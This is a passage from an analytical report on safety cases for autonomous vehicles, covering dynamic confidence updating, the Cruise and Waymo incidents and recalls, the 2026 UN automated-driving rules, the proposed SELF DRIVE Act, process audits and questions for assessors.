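If someone revises the case only once a year, these measurements may not affect it for months. Diemert's doctoral thesis, *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2026), describes an alternative, a dynamic assurance case that takes in new evidence and live data, including safety performance indicators. People use it to make decisions both before release and while the system runs, so they need to know whether to be confident in its current claims.

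In Certus, Diemert's method, an analyst can make belief in a claim depend on whether evidence is available or on the value of an indicator. For C11, the analyst could set belief to "high" when the weekly count is below 90 and lower when it is above 90. A separate rule should cover weeks with no data, because a broken counter would otherwise look like an unusually quiet week. The software recalculates belief in the claims that C11 supports whenever the count changes.

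In Certus, a ten-step method, the team sets its criteria for deployment before it assesses the evidence, which makes it harder to lower the standard after seeing the results. After deployment, the team sets criteria for continued operation, monitors belief and decides how to respond when belief falls. Diemert evaluated Certus with several analyses and a case study. These tested properties such as its sensitivity and how well it works on large arguments, but not whether it is well calibrated.

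### Updating confidence while the system runs

Herd and Heinemann, with two colleagues, apply subjective logic to a system in use. Their method needs an opinion from design-time tests and a stream of results from an indicator. Their example component detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and almost no uncertainty. They then added some uncertainty because the test images might not have been good enough.

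While the car drives, a monitor examines camera images in groups of ten. An image counts as a violation if the component misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The monitor turns each group into an opinion, using the same formulas as for test results, and the method updates the opinion about the claim:

ω′ = ¬ω_SPI ⊠ (ω ⊕ ω_SPI).

Here ω is the old opinion about the claim and ω_SPI is the opinion from the ten images. The symbol ⊕ pools the two as if they were one larger set of results. The symbol ¬ swaps belief and disbelief, and ⊠ uses the swapped opinion to move some of the pooled opinion's belief to disbelief. Confidence therefore rises slowly with good results but falls at once after a violation.

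The table shows an invented example that starts from 90 good results and 8 bad ones. It assumes that the challenge moves a share of belief equal to the disbelief from the ten images.

| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| After ten images with no violations | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| After ten images with three violations, pooled only | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
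| After the same ten images, pooled and challenged | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

Belief would then return to 0.90 only after 27 groups without a violation, compared with two under pooling alone. The researchers chose this severity because they wanted a quick response to danger more than an exact probability.

In a driving-simulator test of the method, belief fell when the component missed several cones, probably because some cones hid others. It then slowly recovered. In a stretch with no violations, belief rose and uncertainty shrank. Some uncertainty remained after a short night-time drive because it supplied too few images. The rule behaves as intended, but the test doesn't show that a belief of 0.66 is the right response to three violations.

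The monitor would be harder to use on a real road, because the simulator knows where every cone is, whereas a real car would need some other way to discover the cones it had missed. The published monitor also counts an image with no cones as a success, so an hour on a road without cones would raise belief in the cone detector. Its threshold is much looser than the test result, so a detector that missed four cones in ten in every image would never cause a violation, and belief in it would keep rising. Engineers could correct both faults by ignoring images without cones and tightening the threshold.

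Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that the method depends on well-chosen thresholds and treats successive groups of images as independent. Neighbouring images of the same cones are nearly identical, so uncertainty will shrink faster than it should.

### Hazards without an indicator

Every indicator belongs to a claim, so a hazard that nobody listed has no indicator. Suppose the shuttle's engineers had never thought of the hidden crossing. The shuttle could stop in front of it every morning, and vans could narrowly miss people stepping out from behind the shuttle, while all four indicators stayed within their limits. Each such week would raise the calculated confidence in the top claim, even though the claim was false.

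The engineers need reports that don't depend on their own list of hazards, because better arithmetic can't make up for what the list leaves out. These reports include complaints, near misses seen by bus drivers, police records, and every occasion when the supervisor stopped the shuttle for a reason the software had not flagged. The engineers can treat each surprise as a defeater and ask which claim should have covered it. They could also track the share of incidents that no indicator had pointed to beforehand. If that share is high, the list is probably incomplete, even if the indicators look good.

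### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted the first collision, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Its software had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car. But after the impact, the software classified the crash as a side collision, so the car began to pull over, according to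 Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Reuters' *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* (2024) attributes this to the software losing track of where the woman was, misjudging which part of the car had hit her, and being wrong about the car's own position.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles on 7 November. In a passage that NHTSA quotes, the company explained that after some collisions a car might try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary", for example when a pedestrian was low on the ground in its path. The recall was meant to keep a car still after such a collision. Cruise had already halted its driverless service, so experience on the road could not show whether the new software worked.

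These documents establish how the car behaved and what Cruise called a defect. Cruise's full safety case is not public, so we have to infer which assumption failed. Pulling over after a scrape makes sense because a stationary car could cause another crash, but it is safe only if the software has correctly identified the collision and nobody is under the car. The design evidently relied on the first condition and had no adequate check on the second. Cruise may have written down both conditions and judged them satisfied, or it may never have thought of them.

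Serious collisions are too rare to provide a useful indicator, but a developer could compare the software's classification of every minor contact with the recordings. A better safeguard would be a rule that the car may not move after a collision until its software has accounted for everyone it was tracking nearby. The software in this crash had tracked the woman until the impact, so this rule could have kept the car still.

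Outsiders also need accurate reports to judge whether a case still holds. In early communications with some regulators, Cruise disclosed that the car had stopped after hitting the woman but did not disclose that it had dragged her (Fortune, 2024). California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly for this reason. The commissioned reports also have limits. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM, and that its report omits GM's internal discussions.

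### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the children are clear. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove past it. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its software already had a feature to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on.

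| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release broadly |
| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring records a car driving past a bus, later judged the first known case |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue an urgent software fix |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |

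Waymo's monitoring recorded the first event within days of the broad release, and its engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. Outsiders noticed the events too. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) traces the investigation to a media report about one car that had passed close to children getting off a bus. The agency asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, a figure needed to calculate a rate. Writing to Waymo on NHTSA's behalf, Topka (2025) stated in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* that the Austin school district had documented 19 violations by late November and had asked the company to keep its cars off the road at school times. Waymo knew of no collisions.

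The fix did not end the problem. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary account. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board had looked at how often people pass school buses illegally, but showing that the car does so less often would not show that it obeys the law.

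The fix was supposed to stop the software from prioritizing traffic flow over waiting for the bus. In January the car waited and asked for help, so the error came from a part of the system that the fix, as described, did not address. An engineer who had written the claim as "the car and its remote staff together keep it stationary until the signals stop" would have looked for evidence about both the car and the staff.

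In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to decide whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo had finished installing it. The problem therefore continued after the repair, though it may not have become more frequent. The faulty release was in broad use for only about two months before the fix, while the agency's first investigation continued for almost a year afterwards, so later incidents could outnumber earlier ones even if the rate fell.

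Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation and acts on it. The number of violations per thousand encounters with stopped buses would be much better evidence.

Waymo's full safety case is not public either. The filings show that Waymo released software that introduced unsafe behaviour. It is reasonable to infer that two claims were false: that the car stays stopped for a school bus with its signals on, and that the August release was no worse than its predecessor in this respect. The filings do not show whether Waymo's release tests included school buses, or whether the cars passed tests that were too easy.

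Waymo's later recalls suggest a pattern. In June 2026 it recalled 3,871 vehicles because some had driven into closed construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this partly to software that wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards. As with the school buses, a rule for one danger had overridden a rule for another. In November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, again over closed freeway lanes and also because cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). The earlier remedy may have left part of the freeway problem unsolved, but the two freeway recalls could also have different causes.

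### Which parts of the case a change affects

After each software change, engineers have to decide which evidence they can keep. Suppose the shuttle's supplier changes how the software predicts where people will walk, so that the shuttle brakes less often for people walking beside the road, but leaves the detector unchanged.

| Part of the case | Effect of the change | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
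| Detection at 12 m (C3) | Probably none, but the software is no longer the version that the supplier tested | Replay the 50,000 encounters and compare the results |
| Braking within half a second (C6) | Braking now depends on the new predictions | Repeat the 100,000 bench runs with varied walking paths |
| Stopping within 12 m once braking (C7) | None | None |
| Number of encounters (C11) | People may behave differently near a shuttle that brakes less | Watch the weekly count |
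| Other hazards | Any function that uses the predictions may behave differently | List those functions and test each one |

Engineers can fill in most of these rows by starting with evidence from the old software and following the argument upwards. For the last row, they have to trace the change through the software instead. Waymo changed its predictions, and the fault appeared through an older feature that used them. If its engineers had reviewed only claims about prediction, they could have missed the claim about school buses. Side effects of changing a learned component are hard to rule out anywhere, so it makes sense to rerun every automatic test and save human judgement for claims that such tests can't settle.

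Small, frequent updates make this much harder. If the shuttle gets new software every two weeks, each version meets at most about 200 people before it is replaced. By the 3/n rule, 200 encounters without a miss give an upper bound of 1,500 misses per 100,000, which is 250 times what C3 allows. Road experience therefore cannot establish C3 for any single version, so nearly all the evidence has to come from replays, bench tests and arguments that little has changed.

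Reviewers also run out of time, because reading a large case in full can take most of two working weeks. The team will have to review only the parts it believes the update affects, and if it misjudges which those are, a false claim can go unread. Urgent repairs add to the time pressure. Waymo began installing its school-bus fix six days after deciding to issue it, and the same release included other changes to how the cars behave around stopped school buses. Acting quickly was reasonable while cars were still passing stopped buses, but combining the changes makes it harder to tell which of them worked.

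Small losses can also add up without any single update looking dangerous. Suppose the shuttle's reviewers accept a new version if its miss rate is no more than 5% higher than the previous version's. After 15 updates, the miss rate could have doubled even though every version passed. The reviewers should therefore also compare each new version with the one described in the case that the regulator read.

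## Approving a system on the strength of its case

Somebody has to decide whether the shuttle may carry passengers. Many people will rely on that decision, and most of them will see very little of the case behind it.

| Reader | Usually sees | Can learn | Has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The whole case, or the right to ask for it | Whether the argument and evidence support the claim | That the company has disclosed every test |
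| Auditor | Procedures, records and staff | Whether the company follows its own method | The conclusion, unless the contract covers it |
| Buyer | A summary, a certificate and the operating limits | Whether the claim covers the buyer's own route | The evidence |
| Member of the public | Published claims, crash figures and recalls | What the company promises, and whether events contradict it | Nearly everything in between |

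### The order in which to read a case

An assessor with two days cannot read a large case in full and has to choose what to read first. A good order is the claim and its scope, the assumptions, the weakest inference, the evidence, the open doubts and the monitoring. The evidence comes after the claim because 100,000 bench runs will impress an assessor who doesn't yet know what they are supposed to establish. This order is a matter of judgement, and experiments have not shown that it works best.

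The top claim in the shuttle's pedestrian branch leaves out people who step out less than 12 m from the shuttle or walk towards it. The assessor notes this and later checks that other branches cover them.

The branch also assumes that ground staff keep the road clear of wet leaves. A phone call to them will show whether anyone sweeps at weekends.

The weakest inference is probably the step from 50,000 recorded encounters to the claim that the software detects nearly everyone in time, because it depends on a learned component and on recordings made elsewhere. The assessor should decide which step is weakest before asking the engineers the same question. Engineers who can't answer haven't looked for the weakest step. If the engineers name a different step from the assessor's, the assessor should examine both closely.

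The assessor can then read all the evidence under that step, including the raw records, and take a random sample of the rest. Suppose a case cites 132 items of evidence and 13 of them do not support their claims. A random sample of 20 has an 89% chance of including at least one of the 13. If only one item is bad, the chance falls to 15%, so random sampling can expose a careless author but will probably miss a single fatal mistake.

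The assessor next reviews the open doubts, such as whether the laser has drifted, and checks who accepted each one and whether their reasons are sound. A large case with no open doubts is more worrying than one with a dozen. The assessor reviews monitoring last because by then they know which assumptions are weak and can check that each has an indicator, a threshold and somebody with the authority to act.

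### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum in which governments agree on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* and a law firm's analysis of the January draft, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), describe what a manufacturer must do:

- run a safety management system, meaning a set of company procedures for managing safety from development to the end of service, and have it audited
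- test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that the simulations are credible
- write a safety case showing that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk
- monitor the vehicles in service and report safety-relevant events to the authorities
- fit a recorder that stores safety data.

The system must also drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. That standard is one of the three that failed to win a majority in the British consultation on self-driving cars.

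The rules contain few numbers. The January draft, for example, requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Nobody can show in advance that a car will never cause a collision, so in practice the assessor has to decide how much risk is unreasonable. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This is sensible for machines that differ so much from one another, but it makes the result depend heavily on the assessor's skill.

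There are two sets of rules because governments work under two treaties.

| | Global technical regulation | UN Regulation No. 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1998 Agreement, whose members include the US and China | 1958 Agreement, whose members include the EU, Britain and Japan |
| Who assesses the safety case | Whoever national law appoints | A national approval authority, before sale |
| Effect in other countries | Each government decides whether and how to adopt it | Countries that apply it recognise each other's approvals |
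| Status in early December 2026 | Adopted, but has no effect until a country writes it into its own law | Not yet in force |

The global technical regulation has to suit both countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and countries where an authority approves them first. Governments may also add to it. China's representative described a national regulation based on the draft, with extra and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

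The UN Regulation cannot enter into force before late January 2027, so no manufacturer can hold an approval under it yet. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) started a six-month period on 28 July, during which the Regulation fails if more than one-fifth of the member countries object. UN News had expected it to take effect sooner, about a month after the vote.

Under mutual recognition, it matters which authority grants an approval. At the January meeting, Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for authorities also apply to those that accept an approval granted elsewhere. Britain's representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants it. A country can therefore admit a driverless car without employing anyone who could assess its safety case. A manufacturer may prefer to apply where it expects the least demanding assessment.

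One proposal for draft guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would let assessors choose test situations based on the claims in the safety case and test inside the operational design domain, at its boundary or outside it. An assessor could take the shuttle out in 6 mm of rain per hour, above its limit of 4 mm, to see whether it stops. Another proposal would require a manufacturer whose vehicle has a collision during testing to find the root cause. If the driving system contributed, the manufacturer would have to show before approval how it had fixed the problem.

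A revised explanation of how many tests of the fallback response are enough leaves out statistical methods and encourages manufacturers to justify the number they chose. An assessor can still apply the 3/n rule, which says that after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the shuttle stops safely in all 30 trials with a failed sensor, it could still fail to do so as often as one time in ten.

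The drafting group's list of unfinished work includes remote assistance, which the first versions do not address, and safety-case requirements, which are to be amended or improved. The lack of coverage of remote assistance is a serious gap, as the remote worker's mistake about the school bus in Austin showed.

### What the SELF DRIVE Act would require

The US has no comparable federal rule. Bob Latta, a Republican congressman from Ohio, introduced the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* in the House of Representatives on 5 February. The bill would forbid a manufacturer to sell an automated driving system in the US without a safety case for it. The case would have to support the manufacturer's conclusion that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and include:

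- the hardware and software, including sensors and backups
- the operational design domain, and how the system drives within it
- the hazard analyses and other engineering methods
- the system's safety performance, with the acceptance criteria the manufacturer used
- how the system anticipates and responds to possible crashes
- how the vehicle meets a list of competencies, such as recognising the edge of its operational design domain, obeying traffic law, and responding to pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses.

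By 30 September 2027, the Secretary of Transportation would also have to issue a safety standard that requires a case for each version of the driving system. The bill does not define "version". If every update counts as a new version, a company that updates its software every two weeks would need 26 cases a year.

Under the bill, manufacturers would certify that their own cases are complete and give them to NHTSA on request. The bill allows for rules on how they do both. NHTSA would not have to read a case before the cars went on sale.

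Sidley points out that US vehicle standards must by law be specific and objective. This requirement is hard to reconcile with safety cases, because an official can confirm objectively that a case contains a hazard analysis but must use judgement to decide whether the analysis missed something. A federal standard could therefore end up checking only that every required heading is present, a test that a weak case can easily pass.

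On 8 February Gus Bilirakis, who chairs the subcommittee handling the bill, offered an *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026). It adds three subjects that a safety case "may include": the company's safety management system, its control of software changes, and its monitoring of vehicles in service. The original bill omitted all three from its required contents. Under either text, Waymo could have met the requirement without explaining how it checks updates, even though an update introduced its school-bus fault. By contrast, the UN rules make safety management and monitoring compulsory.

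The substitute also replaces "unreasonable risk" with a claim that the system "meets the need for motor vehicle safety". This probably changes little, because federal law already defines motor vehicle safety in terms of unreasonable risk.

### What regulators and the public would see

NHTSA could demand any safety case, but neither text requires anyone to publish one. NHTSA would instead publish crash data, except for confidential business information. Manufacturers would report crashes that meet certain criteria, such as a death, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, to a national repository. State agencies could see more of the data, but would have to keep it confidential.

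Manufacturers would also report their mileage every quarter for at least five years. Mileage is needed to calculate crash rates, but it is unclear whether the public would see it. The clause on public sharing covers data collected for the repository, which the bill describes as a store of crash data.

The bill would also stop states from banning the sale of a driving system "if the manufacturer develops a safety case". On a plain reading, the manufacturer gains this protection by writing a case with the required contents, even if no one at NHTSA has read it. States would keep their powers over traffic law, registration and insurance, and injured people could still sue.

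Supporters of the bill want one national standard in place of differing state laws. *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* (Briceno, 2026) reports that Latta presented the bill as a way to settle open questions about public and passenger safety. *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Bilirakis argued driverless cars can save lives by reducing human error, that an industry group representing Waymo pushed for the bill, and that unions resisted it. In testimony for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, Brooks (2026) expressed "grave concerns" about the bill's "broad and unnecessary assertion of federal authority".

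Supporters reasonably argue that a compulsory safety case is better than none, and writing one may help a company find its own mistakes. But the exchange is lopsided, because states would lose the power to keep a dangerous system off the market in return for a document that the federal government need not open. The bill would be much easier to defend if the ban on state action began only after NHTSA had reviewed the case.

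The SELF DRIVE Act has not become law. A House subcommittee approved it by 12 to 11 on 10 February. Debbie Dingell, a Democrat, had co-written the discussion draft, as Smart Cities Dive reports, but Latta introduced the bill alone. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that the full committee had not reached a bipartisan agreement by June.

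The vote it describes was also only in committee, despite that title. On 22 May, the House transportation committee voted 62 to 2 for a large transport bill that includes rules for driverless trucks and buses. Manufacturers would have to show in a safety case that such a vehicle performs at least as safely as one with a human driver. Supporters of the SELF DRIVE Act hoped to attach it to the final transport package. In November, Davis (2026) was already arguing in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* about how the next Congress should write that package. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so Latta will probably have to start again.

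The federal government is also working on requirements for how driverless vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A rule that a car must stay stopped for a school bus would suit American law better than a safety-case standard because an official can test it directly, but it would not help with dangers nobody has thought of.

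### Britain, California and drones

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers authorise a vehicle to drive itself only if it can do so safely and legally. The safety principles under the Act must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A licensed operator is responsible for vehicles with nobody ready to take over. In 2025 the government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027, and to issue permits for pilot passenger services before then.

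In California, a robotaxi company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to put driverless cars into service, and another from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. The department can suspend a permit it has issued, as it did with Cruise three weeks after the collision in San Francisco. A regulator with that power can correct a bad approval quickly, as long as it learns what happened.

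European drone regulators scrutinize more dangerous flights more closely. For flights that carry more than minimal risk, operators commonly use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment. The operator uses the drone's size and speed and the number of people below to work out the risk to people on the ground, then works out the risk of meeting other aircraft. These two risks place the flight at one of six levels, which determines how thoroughly the operator must prove that it meets each safety objective. At the lowest grade of proof, the operator declares that the flight meets the objective. The next grade requires supporting evidence, and at the highest a competent third party must check it.

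A drone inspecting a pipeline across empty farmland may therefore need little more than declarations, while a heavy cargo drone over a city needs outside checks. The SELF DRIVE Act would accept the manufacturer's own certification for both a slow campus shuttle and a car on a freeway. Under the drone method, though, an operator who underestimates the number of people below gets a lower level and so less scrutiny of everything else.

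### What TÜV SÜD checked at Waymo

In 2025 Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety-case programme. This audit and a separate one of remote assistance took several months. The auditors reviewed Waymo's policies on creating claims, finding evidence and managing the safety-case process, and interviewed staff to check that they followed them. TÜV SÜD concluded that the programme adheres to an industry consortium's best practice for assessing safety cases and satisfies ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases.

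TÜV SÜD audited how Waymo makes and manages its case. In its announcement, Waymo describes the audit as a review of "processes for managing and assessing" the programme, and does not report that TÜV SÜD examined the finished argument and agreed that the cars pose no unreasonable risk.

An auditor of the shuttle's case could confirm that every claim has an owner, every test report is signed and a second engineer has reviewed every step, and the case could still contain the mistake about the gentle slope. Somebody has to calculate the stopping distance to find it. But an assessor who repeated the calculation and agreed with the answer would learn nothing about whether the company will check its next update properly.

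Process audits are still useful. A company that loses track of its evidence will eventually rely on a test of the wrong vehicle, and an outsider can detect this without understanding every sensor. But a good process does not make every claim true. Waymo released the software that drove past school buses in the same year as the audit. The remote-assistance audit, which had a similar scope, found that Waymo's policies and practices followed industry guidance, and a few months later a remote worker gave the wrong answer about the bus in Austin. Neither event shows that TÜV SÜD was wrong, because it had not vouched for the software or the worker's answer.

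Waymo's announcement is worded less carefully at the end, where it presents the remote-assistance audit as verifying more than a decade of "engineering rigor and operational excellence". A reader could easily take that to mean TÜV SÜD had found the cars safe.

### What to publish

Companies have good reasons to keep parts of a safety case private. A rival could copy the design, and a vandal could use a list of the conditions in which the cameras fail. Publication may also lead engineers to record fewer doubts, for fear that a lawyer will read them aloud in court.

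Secrecy also excludes people who could find and correct faults in a case. The people who operated the Nimrod could have corrected its safety case, but they did not know that it existed. The two researchers who searched published cases for fallacies mostly found different ones from each other, so a case that one regulator has read in private probably still contains many.

Those who want the case published and those who want it kept confidential are mostly concerned with different parts of it. Readers can understand the top claim, the operating limits, the main assumptions, the accepted doubts and the monitoring thresholds without seeing trade secrets. If the university published these for its shuttle, a groundsman could report that nobody sweeps the road on Sundays, and a wheelchair user could ask how many wheelchair users were in the test recordings. Only the regulator and a few independent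 reviewers would need to see the sensor designs and raw recordings. For doubts about security, the university could publish only how many there are and who accepted them.

A company can also turn a public summary into advertising by leaving out anything awkward. The regulator should therefore compare the summary with the full case and publish a list of the subjects withheld.

### How approval creates trust

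An approval can make a weak case look much stronger than it is. Suppose engineers write that a university's autonomous shuttle is tolerably safe on one route, and list their doubts. The regulator replies that it has no objection. The university announces that the shuttle is "approved", and a local newspaper reports that it is safe. Each statement is a little stronger than the one before, although nobody has added any evidence.

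If one authority approves a car under the UN Regulation and 40 other countries recognise the approval, passengers may think that 41 governments have checked the car, although only one has. If that authority overlooked a hazard, the other 40 countries rely on its mistake, just as Boeing and its regulator relied on a supplier's nail test. Approval can also discourage further checks, because insurers, buyers and journalists assume that somebody competent has already done them.

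The same could happen to the UN rules themselves. The international motoring federation FIA supports them, but its advocacy director called them the start of an evolving framework "rather than the definitive validation of this technology" (FIA, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

A regulator can limit the damage by publishing what it did and did not check. For the shuttle, the notice might read: "We read the argument about pedestrians in full and repeated five track tests. We did not check the recordings behind the detection claim. This approval covers two shuttles for six months." Such a notice is less reassuring than a certificate, but it gives the public a fair idea of how much to rely on the decision. The time limit also means the regulator will review the case again once it has a service record to compare it with.

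### Ten questions for an assessor

An assessor can put these questions to any team that has written a safety case. An answer from the last column should stop approval until the team has a better one.

| Question | Failure behind it | Answer that should stop approval |
|---|---|---|
| What result would show that your top claim is false? | The weak version of the shuttle's case claimed only that it was "safe for pedestrians" | "We would have to judge that at the time." |
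| What does the system do when it reaches its operating limits? | A Waymo car detected flood water that might be impassable, and carried on | "It won't meet those conditions." |
| Who might be nearby and behave in a way you did not design for? | Uber's software did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk | "People aren't supposed to do that." |
| Have the people who run and repair the system confirmed your description of it? | The Nimrod's authors thought that a hot duct was in use only while the engines started | "They haven't seen the case." |
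| Which argument step is weakest, and could its premises be true if its conclusion were false? | An air traffic case claimed that training was valid largely because somebody had specified it | "All the steps are equally strong." |
| Which claims depend on a single test, and what exactly did it test? | Four organisations relied on one nail test of a development battery | "Our supplier has confirmed the result." |
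| What happens if the software misunderstands an emergency? | A Cruise car misclassified a collision and dragged a woman while pulling over | "It moves to a safe place." |
| Where is a person the last safeguard, and how often does that person get it wrong? | A remote worker told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals | "We train our staff carefully." |
| Which serious hazards are still open, and who accepted the risk? | BAE Systems handed over the Nimrod's case with the fatal fire hazard "open" and "unclassified" | "Those are on the list for the next phase." |
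| How do you know that the latest update left each claim true, and who can halt the service if it didn't? | A Waymo update to predictions made cars drive past school buses | "The update didn't affect that part." |
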